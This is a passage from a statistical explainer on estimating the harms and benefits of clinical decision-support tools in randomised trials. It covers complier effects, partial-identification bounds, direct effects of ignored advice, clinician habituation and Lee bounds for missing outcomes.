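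The effect of following the tool in every case, compared with following it in none, is therefore at least 3.8 − 54.2 = −50.4 points and at most 33.8 − 4.2 = +29.6 points. The trial results are consistent with either a large benefit or a large harm to patients as a whole.

The bounds are 80 points wide because 80% of patients are always-takers or never-takers, and one of the two rates is missing for each group. In general, the width is 100 points minus the complier share.

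In 1997 Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl derived the sharp bounds for yes-or-no data without assuming monotonicity. Their bounds can be narrower than Manski's because they use everything that random assignment implies. Chen and colleagues explain that the two coincide whenever monotonicity holds, because the assumption restricts the data so that the extra conditions in Balke and Pearl's formula no longer narrow the bounds. The counts in the main example are consistent with there being no defiers, so both methods give −50.4 to +29.6. Ruling out defiers does not help, because knowing which clinicians would agree does not show how their patients would fare under the other decision.

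*Adding covariates to bounds* (Jonzon, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier proof that computing the Balke–Pearl bounds within groups of patients and averaging them never widens the bounds and sometimes narrows them. In the main example, this would not narrow the bounds if monotonicity held in every group, because the width in each group would be 100 points minus that group's complier share, and the average width would still be 80 points.

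A real trial of decision support shows the same pattern. Physicians were randomly assigned to receive either a computer reminder or no reminder when a patient with a scheduled visit was eligible for a flu vaccine. The outcome was hospital admission for flu-related illness. *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct* (2014) reanalyses the trial as a side application and describes defiers as unlikely, because a defier would be a patient who gets the vaccine only if no reminder appears. Swanson and Hernán (2014), in *Think Globally, Act Globally*, report bounds of −24 to +64 points for the effect of vaccinating everyone. These bounds are 88 points wide, which corresponds to a complier share of about 12%.

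The bounds are wide partly because they compare universal following with a policy no hospital is considering, in which no clinician takes the recommended action, even in textbook cases where the treatment is obvious. Comparing universal following with the arm that saw the advice is closer to a real choice, and only the never-takers' care would change. Their contribution to overall harm, now 3.0 points, could fall to 0 or rise to 30, so making the advice compulsory would change overall harm by between −3.0 and +27.0 points. That range is still very wide, but the best case is now modest, because overriding the clinicians could prevent at most the 300 harms per 10,000 patients that happen when they decline the advice.

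### Is the effect among compliers worth reporting?

Some statisticians and economists object that the LATE is an effect nobody set out to estimate. The economist Angus Deaton compared its users to people who can control where a light falls, let it fall anywhere, and then claim that whatever it shows is what they were looking for. Imbens replied to Deaton and other critics in *Better LATE Than Nothing* (2009). He accepts that researchers often want to know the effect in the whole population. He defends the LATE because the data support it, whereas extending it to everyone else requires different and usually less credible assumptions. He would report the LATE and the extended estimate separately, so that readers can see which result depends on those assumptions.

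His example is the Vietnam War draft lottery, which decided by chance which American men were liable to serve. The compliers are the men who served because of their lottery number. They are the right group to study if the government wants to compensate people whom the draft forced into service, but not if it is planning a universal draft. The lottery provides no information about men whose poor health would have kept them out whatever their number.

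The epidemiologists Swanson and Hernán object that nobody can identify the compliers, so a doctor would not know which patients the finding applies to. They add that who counts as a complier depends on the instrument, because a different way of encouraging the same treatment would change which patients take it up. They also argue that researchers choose the LATE because they expect effects to vary between patients, which is also the reason not to extend it to other patients.

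The first two objections are somewhat weaker for decision support. A hospital that switches on the tool does not need to identify the compliers, because the display will change decisions in the same kinds of cases as it did in the trial, provided that clinicians respond to it in the same way. The instrument is also the policy the hospital is considering. If the hospital redesigns the alert, the second objection applies in full, because the new version will have its own compliers.

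The third objection holds. Suppose that another hospital persuades its clinicians to agree with the advice in 90% of cases when it is displayed, and that they still agree in 50% when it is hidden. Multiplying the new complier share of 40% by the LATE of 3 points predicts 1.2 points of extra harm. But half of those compliers would have been never-takers in the original trial, where never-takers were the highest-risk patients. The data provide no evidence that the advice would affect these patients in the same way as the original compliers.

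Swanson and Hernán add that the LATE does not extend naturally to treatments that vary over time. On hospital wards, for example, a tool may give a new recommendation every day. Over a five-day stay, a clinician can agree or disagree in 32 different sequences, so "complier" no longer describes the whole stay. Models for such sequences exist, but they require detailed assumptions about the treatment's effect. It is simpler to analyse one decision per patient, but this ignores the other decisions.

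As an alternative, they recommend bounding the effect in the whole population and using medical knowledge to rule out implausible extremes. In the flu trial, they suppose that at most 10% of never-takers would go to hospital if vaccinated, and at most 10% of always-takers if not vaccinated. With monotonicity, the bounds shrink to between −7 and +2 points. Lowering the cap for never-takers to 5% gives −7 to −2, a clear benefit. The estimated LATE was −12 points, so under either cap it would overstate the benefit of vaccinating everybody. But whether the bounds show a benefit at all depends on choosing 5% or 10%, and the trial provides no evidence for that choice.

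In *Rejoinder*, Imbens (2014) points out that he had recommended reporting both the bounds and the LATE. He invents two trials to show what is lost by reporting only the bounds. In both, half the patients are compliers, half are never-takers, and the bounds on the effect for all patients run from −18.75 to +31.25 points. Yet the effect among compliers is −25 points in the first trial and +25 in the second. The bounds coincide because the never-takers' untreated event rate works out at 12.5% in the first trial and 62.5% in the second. The higher rate leaves far more room for improvement, which offsets the compliers' worse result in the second trial. A safety board that saw only the bounds would treat the two trials alike, although the second contains strong evidence of harm.

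Imbens also questions whether the average effect over the whole trial population should be given priority. Trial participants are seldom a random sample of the people who will later receive the treatment, so applying that average to those people requires extrapolation too. This is a fair point, but starting from the effect in compliers requires an additional extrapolation, from compliers to everyone in the trial.

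Pearl asked in the title of a 2011 paper whether principal stratification is a goal or a tool. It works well as a tool, since the strata gave both the LATE and the bounds above in a few lines of arithmetic. Making a stratum's effect the goal of a trial is more contentious. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects that such an effect concerns an unknown group, which may be tiny or empty, and rests on assumptions that no real experiment could refute. Even so, the ICH framework, the international guidance on defining treatment effects in drug trials, recognises the principal stratum as one of its strategies, as *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* describes.

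Two statisticians disagreed about principal strata in a panel at the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*. Devan Mehrotra defended them, having used one for the primary analysis of a major HIV vaccine trial. Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected that nobody knows who belongs to such a stratum, in the trial or in the next population, and that behaviour often changes once results come out. He objected less to the stratum of compliers, at least in a double-blind trial whose control arm has no access to the treatment.

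Trials of AI advice meet neither of his conditions. Clinicians in the control arm often take the recommended action without seeing the advice, and clinicians in the intervention arm know they are seeing advice. The LATE is still worth reporting for patient harm because compliers are the patients whose treatment the tool altered, and a hospital has reason to care about them even if the result doesn't extend to anyone else. The estimate's credibility depends heavily on the assumption that the advice did not affect patients whose treatment stayed the same.

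## What if the tool affects patients even when its advice is ignored?

Suppose a tool recommends stopping a patient's antibiotic. The clinician reads the recommendation, disagrees and continues the drug, as she would have done without the tool. The case is a never-taker, and under the exclusion restriction the patient fares exactly as he would have if the software had hidden the advice. But reading it may have changed other parts of his care, which a record of agreement leaves out:

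| Route | What might happen | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tests | She orders a scan to settle the disagreement. It may reveal an abscess, or the contrast dye may injure his kidneys. | Either way |
| Delay | She spends ten minutes on the tool's explanation while his next dose waits. | More |
| Distraction | She deals with the alert and misses his falling blood pressure. | More |
| A related choice | She continues the antibiotic but lowers the dose. | Either way |
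| Better notes | She writes down why she is continuing, so the night team doesn't stop the drug by mistake. | Less |
| False reassurance | She was going to stop the drug anyway, and because the tool agrees, she skips the follow-up blood test. | More |

Showing the advice can raise or lower harm directly, meaning other than through the clinician's agreement with it, and this direct effect can differ between strata. False reassurance affects always-takers, because their clinicians learn that the tool agrees with them, while extra tests are more likely after a disagreement.

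### Advice that physicians adapt

Physicians can use advice without following it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six written cases of complex sepsis each. For each case, the physician chose one of 14 to 16 options for how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give over the next four hours. Five experts had rated every option beforehand, and the top-rated ones counted as optimal. The researchers randomly assigned each physician one of three kinds of AI advice and withheld it in one randomly chosen case.

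| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but no kind of advice led to significantly different performance from no advice. In these hard cases, physicians who saw a recommendation chose well 56.3% of the time, although only 31.8% of the recommendations were good.

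They did so partly by choosing neighbouring plans, for example the recommended amount of fluid with one step more blood-pressure medication. When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose a neighbouring plan in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without AI. When it was good, they chose one in 21.3%, compared with 48.7% without AI. When the recommendation was poor, neighbouring plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. A few physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient. Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop sorting decisions into "followed" and "not followed". However, they added the analysis of neighbouring plans after collecting the data, and expert ratings are only a proxy for patient outcomes.

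Dividing by the complier share would be badly misleading here. A single recommendation raised exact agreement by 18.8 points, from 8.0% to 26.8%, and optimal choices by 9.2 points. Dividing 9.2 by 18.8 would imply that each changed decision became 49 points more likely to be optimal. But the recommended treatments were optimal only about a third of the time, and physicians showed no clear tendency to adopt the good ones more than the poor ones. Much of the gain, if it is real, must have come from decisions that would be classed as disagreement in a yes-or-no record.

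### A kidney alert followed by more deaths

Harm can also rise when an alert barely changes the recorded care. ELAIA-1, a trial at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island, tested an alert for acute kidney injury, an abrupt loss of kidney function. A fixed rule, not AI, triggered the alert when a patient's blood creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, rose by a set amount. The pop-up reported the injury and linked to a set of low-risk tests, but recommended no treatment for the particular patient.

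*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports results for 6,030 patients. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% of those without it had died, needed dialysis or developed a worse stage of kidney injury. At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of patients with the alert died (59 of 379), compared with 8.6% of those without it (33 of 386). At the four teaching hospitals, deaths were slightly less common with the alert, but chance could explain the difference.

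A real effect on deaths at the non-teaching hospitals seems quite possible, but one trial with 92 deaths there cannot establish it. The p-value was 0.003, and adjusting for patients' condition at the start reduced the relative risk from 1.82 to 1.58, with an interval from 1.08 to 2.31. The death rate at those hospitals two years before the trial had also been 8.6%, so the control group's rate does not seem to have been unusually low. However, the researchers grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results, and they call the finding hypothesis-generating.

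Nobody has found a mechanism for the deaths. "We don't have one clear culprit," Wilson said in Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021). Across the trial, the alert raised the share of patients with orders for intravenous fluids from 34.8% to 38.4%, and for urine tests from 14.9% to 17.0%. Staff recorded the kidney injury in 70.0% of cases with the alert, compared with 63.0% without it. Wilson and colleagues found that fluids, drugs, specialist consultations and the number of other alerts did not account for the deaths. They speculate that the alert distracted clinicians from more important care, or pushed them to act when nothing was needed.

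It is also hard to attribute all the extra deaths to fluids. The adjusted difference in fluid orders across the trial was 3.8 points. If it was similar at the non-teaching hospitals, attributing all 7.0 points of extra deaths to those orders would mean an effect of 7.0 / 0.038 = 184 points per changed order. No effect on a yes-or-no outcome can exceed 100 points. Chance may have inflated the 7.0, but an impossible ratio suggests that the tool also affects patients in ways other than through the recorded decision.

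Later evidence on such alerts is mixed. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found less progression of kidney injury, but more dialysis and no reduction in deaths.

### How a direct effect changes the estimate

In the main example, showing the advice raised harm by 0.6 points overall, and 20% of cases were compliers. Let d be the average direct effect on the other 80%, in percentage points. The overall effect is then the sum of two parts:

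0.6 = 0.2 × (effect among compliers) + 0.8 × d

Rearranging gives:

Effect among compliers = (0.6 − 0.8d) / 0.2 = 3 − 4d

| Direct effect on the other 80% (d) | Effect among compliers |
|---|---|
| −0.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 0 | 3.0 points |
| 0.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 0.75 points | 0 |
| 1.0 point | −1.0 point |

The usual ratio understates the harm to compliers if the advice also prompted better notes and saved a few of the other patients (d = −0.2), and overstates that harm if the advice distracted clinicians. At d = 1, following the tool would have helped the compliers, even though the standard estimate is a harm of 3 points.

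The direct effect is multiplied by four because there are four other patients for every complier. The smaller the share of decisions a tool changes, the more the estimate depends on the tool's direct effect on everyone else. In the Dane County courts, where compliers made up 5.6% of cases, there were about 17 other cases for each complier, so a direct effect of only 0.1 points would have shifted the estimate by 1.7 points.

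The formula can also include a separate direct effect for each of the two other strata. Always-takers are 50% of patients and never-takers are 30%, so 0.8d becomes 0.5 times the direct effect on always-takers plus 0.3 times the direct effect on never-takers. If only never-takers were affected, 2 points of extra harm among them would reduce the complier effect to zero. If only always-takers were affected, 1.2 points would be enough.

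Trial data can sometimes reveal a direct effect. *Testing Mechanisms* (Kwon and Roth, 2024) develops tests of whether a treatment works only through a given mechanism, here the clinician's agreement, and derives bounds on the effect among people for whom the mechanism stays the same. In the example, the 5,000 always-takers had 200 harms with the advice hidden. If the exclusion restriction holds, they should have about 200 with it shown, so the group whose clinicians agreed with displayed advice should have at least that many. A count of only 150 in that group would mean that showing the advice had prevented some harms among always-takers. The actual count was 380, so this check does not reveal a direct effect.

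Passing it proves little, though. Without the exclusion restriction, nobody knows how those 380 harms divide between the always-takers and the 2,000 compliers. The compliers could account for none or all of them, so their harm rate with the advice shown was between 0% and 19%. With the advice hidden, the never-takers and compliers had 420 harms between them, so the compliers' rate was between 0% and 21%. The effect among compliers could therefore be anywhere from −21 to +19 points. Random assignment and monotonicity give only that range, and adding the exclusion restriction narrows it to a single figure of 3 points.

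### When showing the advice puts clinicians off

Monotonicity can also fail. Suppose that 25% of cases are compliers and 5% are defiers, in which the clinician would have taken the recommended action but abandons it after reading the tool's clumsy explanation. Agreement still rises by 20 points (25 − 5). Suppose also that agreeing with the tool raises harm by 1 point among compliers and lowers it by 7 points among defiers. Showing the advice then raises harm among defiers by 7 points, because their clinicians stop agreeing. The overall effect is 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 7 = 0.6 points, so the usual ratio is 0.6 / 0.20 = 3, while the true effect among compliers is 1.

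The following numbers fit this account and also reproduce every count in the original trial table:

| Stratum | Patients per arm | Harms, advice hidden | Harms, advice shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 4,500 | 185 | 185 |
| Never-takers | 2,500 | 250 | 250 |
| Compliers | 2,500 | 170 | 195 |
| Defiers | 500 | 15 | 50 |
| All | 10,000 | 620 | 680 |

No analysis of the trial's counts could distinguish this situation from the one without defiers, but a hospital should respond to the two differently. If there are no defiers, the tool gives bad advice in the cases where clinicians yield to it, and it needs a better model or should be switched off. In the table above, 35 of the 60 extra harms happen because the display discourages clinicians from doing something that would have helped, and rewriting the explanation might prevent those 35.

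However many defiers there are, they distort the estimate only if agreeing has a different effect in them than in compliers. The ratio exceeds the true complier effect by the defiers' share, multiplied by the difference between the two effects (complier minus defier) and divided by the gap in agreement. Here that is 5 × (1 − (−7)) / 20 = 2 points.

### How large a violation would overturn the result?

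Nobody knows the true direct effect or the share of defiers. In a breakdown analysis, the researcher calculates how far the assumptions of no direct effect and no defiers would have to be violated to overturn a particular conclusion, and readers can judge whether a violation that large is plausible. Picchetti (2025), in *Breakdown Analysis for Instrumental Variables with Binary Outcomes*, defines the robust region as the set of violations under which the conclusion still holds; the breakdown point is the edge of that region.

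If there are no defiers, the conclusion that following the tool harmed compliers holds for any direct effect below 0.75 points, the breakdown point. For the stronger conclusion that the harm was at least 1 point, the breakdown point is 0.5. Under the exclusion restriction, about 6.25% of patients outside the complier stratum come to harm, so a direct effect of 0.75 points would increase their risk by 12% in relative terms. That is a large effect for an alert that didn't change the recorded decision, but it is hard to rule out by experiment. Even with 6,030 patients, the interval around ELAIA-1's overall difference ran from −1.4 to 2.7 points.

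With defiers there are two unknowns, their share and how much their effect differs from the compliers', so the breakdown point becomes a line called the breakdown frontier. In the example, the complier effect falls to zero when the share in per cent times the difference in points equals 60:

| Share of defiers | How far the compliers' effect must exceed the defiers' to overturn the conclusion |
|---|---|
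| 2% | 30 points |
| 5% | 12 points |
| 10% | 6 points |
| 30% (the most the data allow) | 2 points |

A few defiers would therefore reverse the result only if they were very different from compliers. *Sensitivity of LATE Estimates to Violations of the Monotonicity Assumption* (2021) develops the full version of this method, which also uses the distribution of outcomes. This can tighten the bounds on compliers as the assumed share of defiers grows, so the frontier does not always fall steadily as it does here.

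Picchetti's own analysis concerns the assumption of random assignment, which is far less secure in studies that do not randomise. He re-examined a well-known study that estimated the effect of family size on women's employment, using the sexes of a family's children as a source of chance variation in family size. The breakdown points were statistically indistinguishable from zero, so even a tiny violation might overturn the study's conclusions. *Sensitivity Analysis for Instrumental Variables Under Joint Relaxations of Monotonicity and Independence* (2026) combines violations of random assignment with defiers in one frontier. This approach would suit a trial in which staff may have tampered with the allocation and some clinicians react against the tool.

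### Checking people who never use the tool

Another way to look for a direct effect is to examine people who had access to a tool but never used it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this placebo check in a trial outside medicine. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 customer-service agents an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send a suggestion, edit it first or ignore it, and 17.9% of those with access never used one. If access affects performance only through use, these agents' performance should have changed in the same way as the control group's.

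| Outcome | Effect of access, all agents (standard error) | Effect of access, agents who never used it (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem, log scale | −0.082 (0.012) | +0.010 (0.019) |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.042 (0.018) | +0.039 (0.030) |

None of the effects among non-users was statistically significant, and Ni and colleagues take this as support for the exclusion restriction. The check is fairly convincing for speed, because the estimate is near zero and its interval excludes effects close in size to the overall effect. It is weak for ratings, because the estimate among non-users is almost as large as the overall effect of access and its interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.10. If access alone raised every agent's rating by 0.039 points, full use of the suggestions would add only about 0.01 points, rather than the 0.18 that Ni and colleagues report.

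The non-users also chose not to use the assistant, and nobody can identify their counterparts in the control group. Ni and colleagues compared changes within each agent over time, which removes stable differences between agents but not differences in how fast they were improving. Most of the agents had been in the job only four or five months.

The definition of use also matters. An agent who read every suggestion and then typed her own reply would count as a non-user, so a direct effect among non-users could come from reading the suggestions. In a hospital, a check on clinicians who never opened the advice would miss this effect, because it would occur among clinicians who read the advice and rejected it.

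A trial of clinical advice can better isolate the tool's direct effect by choosing which patients to compare before randomisation. If an earlier pilot shows that clinicians almost always make the same decision for textbook cases with or without the tool, the team can compare harm between the arms in those cases alone. Randomisation keeps the comparison fair, and changed decisions cannot explain much of any difference. But any direct effect may be smaller in textbook cases than in difficult ones, where clinicians have more reason to think about advice they reject.

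### Clinicians change as they use the tool

The same case can move to another stratum as the clinician gains experience with the tool. At Alibaba, agents used the suggestions in a growing share of chats over the four weeks, mainly because they sent more suggestions unedited.

Wang and Baiocchi model three ways in which clinicians may change. Under automation bias, they agree more with all advice, right or wrong. Under alert fatigue, each wrong recommendation makes them less willing to agree with the next. Under calibrated reliance, they learn to tell good advice from bad. The first row of the table is the earlier example, in which the tool is right 80% of the time and the trial shows advice in a random half of each clinician's cases, so that only half of the habit builds up. The remaining rows apply the same set-up to alert fatigue and calibrated reliance:

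| Pattern | Change in agreement if clinicians always saw the advice | Error in the trial's estimate of correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | +20 points | Benefit understated by 6 points |
| Alert fatigue | −4 points | Benefit overstated by 1.2 points |
| Calibrated reliance | +20 points when the tool is right, −20 when it is wrong | Benefit understated by 10 points |

The error from alert fatigue is largest for a tool that is right 75% of the time. Clinicians have fewer reasons to lose patience with a more accurate tool, and a less accurate one offers less benefit for fatigue to reduce.

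Experience can also change the effect among compliers. Suppose that showing the advice to new users raises agreement by 20 points whether the advice is right or wrong. Among their compliers, 80% get right advice and 20% get wrong advice, a net gain of 60 correct decisions per 100 compliers. After long use with calibrated reliance, showing right advice raises agreement by 40 points and showing wrong advice no longer raises it. Every complier now gets right advice, so the gain rises to 100 per 100 even though the software has not changed. Under automation bias or alert fatigue, the complier share changes but the gain per 100 compliers stays at 60 in this model.

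Clinicians' past exposure to the tool can also contaminate later control cases. A clinician who has seen many kidney alerts may start to spot kidney injury without them. The ELAIA-1 team enrolled 20% more patients to allow for this, but acknowledged that a larger sample does not remove the bias. They found no sign that the alert's effect changed during the trial.

In the main example, suppose clinicians have learned from the tool and now make the recommended decision in 55% of cases where its advice is hidden, up from 50%, so the gap in agreement falls to 15 points. If the extra decisions raise harm by the same 3 points each, the intention-to-treat effect falls to 0.45 points, and the ratio is still 0.45 / 0.15 = 3. The trial would then understate the harm from switching the tool on, even though its estimate for compliers was correct. If the clinicians had also learned something else, such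 as ordering fewer tests, the ratio would be wrong too.

Effects can also spread between clinicians. Colleagues share opinions about the tool and compete for the same beds. If the advice leads one doctor to send more patients to intensive care, another doctor's control patient may not get a bed there. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites when such effects are likely.

To separate first reactions from habits, they define four effects at a given point in a trial. Suppose these are the harm rates in month six, for similar patients of clinicians with different histories:

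| Clinician's history | Harm rate in month six |
|---|---|
| Has never had the tool | 6.2% |
| Sees its advice for the first time in month six | 6.6% |
| Has seen its advice since the start | 7.0% |
| Had the tool from the start and loses it in month six | 6.4% |

The immediate effect compares first-time users with clinicians who have never had the tool, and is +0.4 points. The habituation effect compares long-term users with first-time users, and is also +0.4. Together they add up to the global effect of +0.8. The skilling effect compares clinicians who have just lost the tool with those who never had it, and is +0.2, which suggests that using the tool has eroded clinicians' own skills. If the immediate effect were harmful and the habituation effect protective, training clinicians before they used the tool on real patients might avoid the early harm.

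Only 51 of the 274 trials in their review looked at repeated use, so few could draw these distinctions. Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design, which randomises clinicians to one of four kinds of schedule. Some always have the tool, some never have it, some gain it at staggered dates, and the rest start with it and lose it at staggered dates. At each date after the start, the trial contains clinicians with all four histories in the table.

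The new design is less precise because each comparison uses only some of the clinicians. In simulations of automation bias where constant exposure raised agreement by 20 points, the design needed about 175 clinicians to have a smaller total error than randomising each case. When exposure raised agreement by 5 points, it needed about 3,700. The median trial in the review had 89 clinicians. A small trial may do better to give each clinician the tool throughout or not at all, which estimates the global effect more precisely but cannot divide it into immediate and habituation effects.

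The design allows a fair comparison of harm between schedules however the advice affects patients. But to estimate effects among compliers, Wang and Baiocchi still need the exclusion restriction, which is the assumption that the advice affects patients only through the recorded decision. They also assume that the software gives a single recommendation and does not change. A language model's answer depends on what the clinician types, and some assistants adapt to their users, so the advice may change along with the clinician's response to it.

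## What can be said when the tool changes which patients are observed?

In the main example, the researchers recorded every patient's outcome. In real trials they miss some outcomes, and showing clinicians the tool's advice can change which ones. A clinician who reads a warning may book a check-up that brings the patient back, so the researchers record a harm they would otherwise have missed. Randomisation balances the patients assigned to each arm, but not necessarily the ones who remain in the analysis.

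| What the advice changes | Example | Does the missing outcome exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Who enters the trial | A clinician who sees the advice feels safe enrolling frail patients whom she would otherwise leave out. | Yes |
| Who returns for follow-up | The advice recommends a check-up, and the patient comes back. | Yes |
| Which clinicians stay | A clinician tired of alerts leaves the trial, and the record of her patients stops. | Yes |
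| Who gets tested | The advice prompts a blood test that reveals kidney injury. | Yes |
| Who survives | The trial counts readmissions after discharge, and the patient dies in hospital. | No |

When a trial randomises clinicians first and enrols their patients afterwards, clinicians may leave some patients out. Those patients never appear in the trial's records, so nobody knows how many outcomes are missing. The team can avoid this by enrolling every eligible patient automatically, or at least by counting those it did not enrol.

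Changes in testing are easy to overlook because an untested patient can look the same in the records as an unharmed one. Suppose 10% of patients in each arm suffer a kidney injury that only a blood test can reveal. Clinicians test a random 40% of patients without the tool's advice and a random 60% with it. The records show injuries in 4% and 6% of patients, an apparent rise of 2 percentage points, although the tool injured nobody. The analysis should treat untested patients' outcomes as unknown rather than count those patients as unharmed. Testing everyone on a fixed day would solve the problem.

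The outcome in the last row cannot be recovered, because a patient who died in hospital has no readmission status. Statisticians call this truncation by death. Truncation by death and missing data can occur in the same trial. *Causal Inference with Outcomes Truncated by Death and Missing Not at Random* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a study of HIV drugs, in which the outcome was whether a patient's count of CD4 immune cells had risen after 96 weeks. Some patients had died by then, so they had no count. Others were alive but did not attend, perhaps because they felt too ill, so their counts existed but nobody measured them.

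Li and colleagues estimate the drugs' effect by assuming that, among survivors with the same result and background, treatment does not influence who attends. That assumption may be reasonable for two drug regimens, but it would fail for a tool that recommends check-ups.

### Why the observed patients are not comparable

*Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) uses a made-up drug trial to show how badly a comparison of survivors can go wrong. The outcome is quality of life two years later, with higher scores better.

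| Group | Share of patients | Average score with the drug | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| Survive only with the drug | 40% | 600 | – |
| Survive only without the drug | 20% | – | 800 |
| Die either way | 20% | – | – |

Survivors who took the drug average 700, because a third of them come from the first group and two thirds from the second. Survivors who did not take it average 750, with half from the first group and half from the third, so the drug seems to lower quality of life by 50 points. But patients in the first group, the only ones who would have a score with or without the drug, gain 200 points from it. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026), in *Identification multiplicity across study designs*, note that such a comparison of survivors need not be a causal effect in any fixed population.

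The remedy is to compare the arms among patients whose outcome would be recorded whether the software showed or hid the advice, so that S(1) = S(0) = 1. This always-observed stratum extends the idea of always-survivors to any kind of missing outcome. Randomisation balances it between the arms, as it does any principal stratum. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (Wang, Zhou and Richardson, 2016) traces the idea to James Robins, who proposed studying always-survivors in 1986. Frangakis and Rubin later included the group in their general theory of principal strata, and in 2003 Junni Zhang and Rubin derived bounds on the effect within it.

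If the missing outcomes exist but were not recorded, the effect among all patients is also well defined, and a trial team may prefer to bound that effect. Only the always-observed patients have two outcomes to compare when outcomes are missing because patients died.

### Worst-case bounds for all patients

A second hypothetical trial has 10,000 patients per arm and incomplete follow-up. For now, it doesn't matter how often clinicians follow the advice.

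| Arm | Patients assigned | Outcomes observed | Harms observed | Harm rate among the observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown | 10,000 | 9,500 | 665 | 7.0% |
| Advice hidden | 10,000 | 9,000 | 540 | 6.0% |

The naive difference is +1.0 point, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 1.7, so chance alone would rarely produce it. But the trial lacks outcomes for 500 patients in one arm and 1,000 in the other.

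If all these patients were alive at the end, their outcomes exist even where they were not observed. Worst-case bounds can then be calculated as Manski did for non-adherence, by replacing each missing outcome with its lowest and then its highest possible value. He and the econometrician Joel Horowitz applied this method to missing outcomes in 2000.

- With the advice shown, harm affected at least 665 of the 10,000 patients (6.65%) and at most 665 + 500 = 1,165 (11.65%).
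- With the advice hidden, it affected at least 540 (5.4%) and at most 540 + 1,000 = 1,540 (15.4%).

The lowest possible effect is 6.65 − 15.4 = −8.75 points, and the highest is 11.65 − 5.4 = +6.25 points. The bounds are 15 points wide because 5% of outcomes are missing in one arm and 10% in the other. They require no assumption beyond random assignment, but both extremes are implausible. For the effect to be −8.75 points, all the missing patients in one arm and none in the other would have to have been harmed.

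### Trimming the arm with more observed patients

The bounds for the always-observed patients are narrower if we assume that every patient the trial would observe with the advice hidden would also be observed with the advice shown. This is the monotonicity assumption again, applied to observation instead of agreement.

All 9,000 observed patients in the arm with hidden advice are then always-observed, and their harm rate is 540 / 9,000 = 6.0%. In the other arm, the 9,500 observed patients consist of about 9,000 always-observed patients and 500 whom the trial observes only because it showed the advice. Nobody can tell which 500 these are, but there are only two extremes:

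- If none of the 500 came to harm, all 665 harms belong to the always-observed. Their rate is 665 / 9,000 = 7.39%, and the effect is 7.39 − 6.0 = +1.39 points.
- If all 500 came to harm, only 165 harms belong to the always-observed. Their rate is 165 / 9,000 = 1.83%, and the effect is 1.83 − 6.0 = −4.17 points.

The effect among the always-observed is therefore between −4.17 and +1.39 points. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) introduced the procedure that gives these bounds and proved that they are sharp. The procedure trims the 500 surplus patients (5.3% of the observed) from the arm with more observed patients, once from the top of the range of outcomes and once from the bottom, to give the two bounds.

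The naive difference of +1.0 lies inside the bounds and would be right if the 500 extra patients had the same 7% harm rate as everyone else observed in their arm. The effect would be zero if 125 of them (25%) had come to harm. A rate that high is quite possible if the tool selects the sickest patients for check-ups, but much less likely if the extra patients returned because of a routine reminder.

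Lee applied his method to Job Corps, an American programme of residential job training for disadvantaged young people. A lottery decided which applicants could enrol, and he wanted to know whether the training raised hourly wages. Only people with jobs have wages, and by week 208 about 61% of the programme group had a job, compared with 57% of the control group. Lee assumed that the programme put some people into work and kept nobody out of it. Trimming 6.8% of the employed programme group bounded the effect on wages between about −2% and +9%. The worst-case bounds were much wider, from about −75% to +80%, because more than 40% of the wages were missing.

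The trimmed result applies only to people who would have had a job with or without the programme. Blanco, Flores and Flores-Lagunes (2011), in *Bounds on Average and Quantile Treatment Effects of Job Corps Training*, estimate that this group made up 57% of the applicants. They estimate that another 4% had a job only because of the programme, and that 39% would not have had one with or without it.

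*Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization* (2026) shows that the standard bounds are invalid if the share of patients assigned to treatment differs between randomisation blocks. In a trial that randomises separately within each clinic, the clinics are the blocks.

### Why rare harms are so easily lost

Trimming a few per cent of patients can remove most of the harms, whereas similar trimming changed average wages only moderately. In the hypothetical trial, the 500 extra patients could account for 500 of the 665 harms.

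When the arms are the same size, the calculation needs only two counts. Showing the advice produced 125 extra recorded harms (665 − 540) and 500 extra observed patients (9,500 − 9,000).

Upper bound = extra harms / always-observed = 125 / 9,000 = +1.39 points

Lower bound = (extra harms − extra patients) / always-observed = (125 − 500) / 9,000 = −4.17 points

(The second formula assumes that the arm with the advice has at least as many harms as there are extra patients. If it has fewer, the harm rate there could be zero.) So the extra harms must outnumber the extra patients for the bounds to establish that the tool causes harm.

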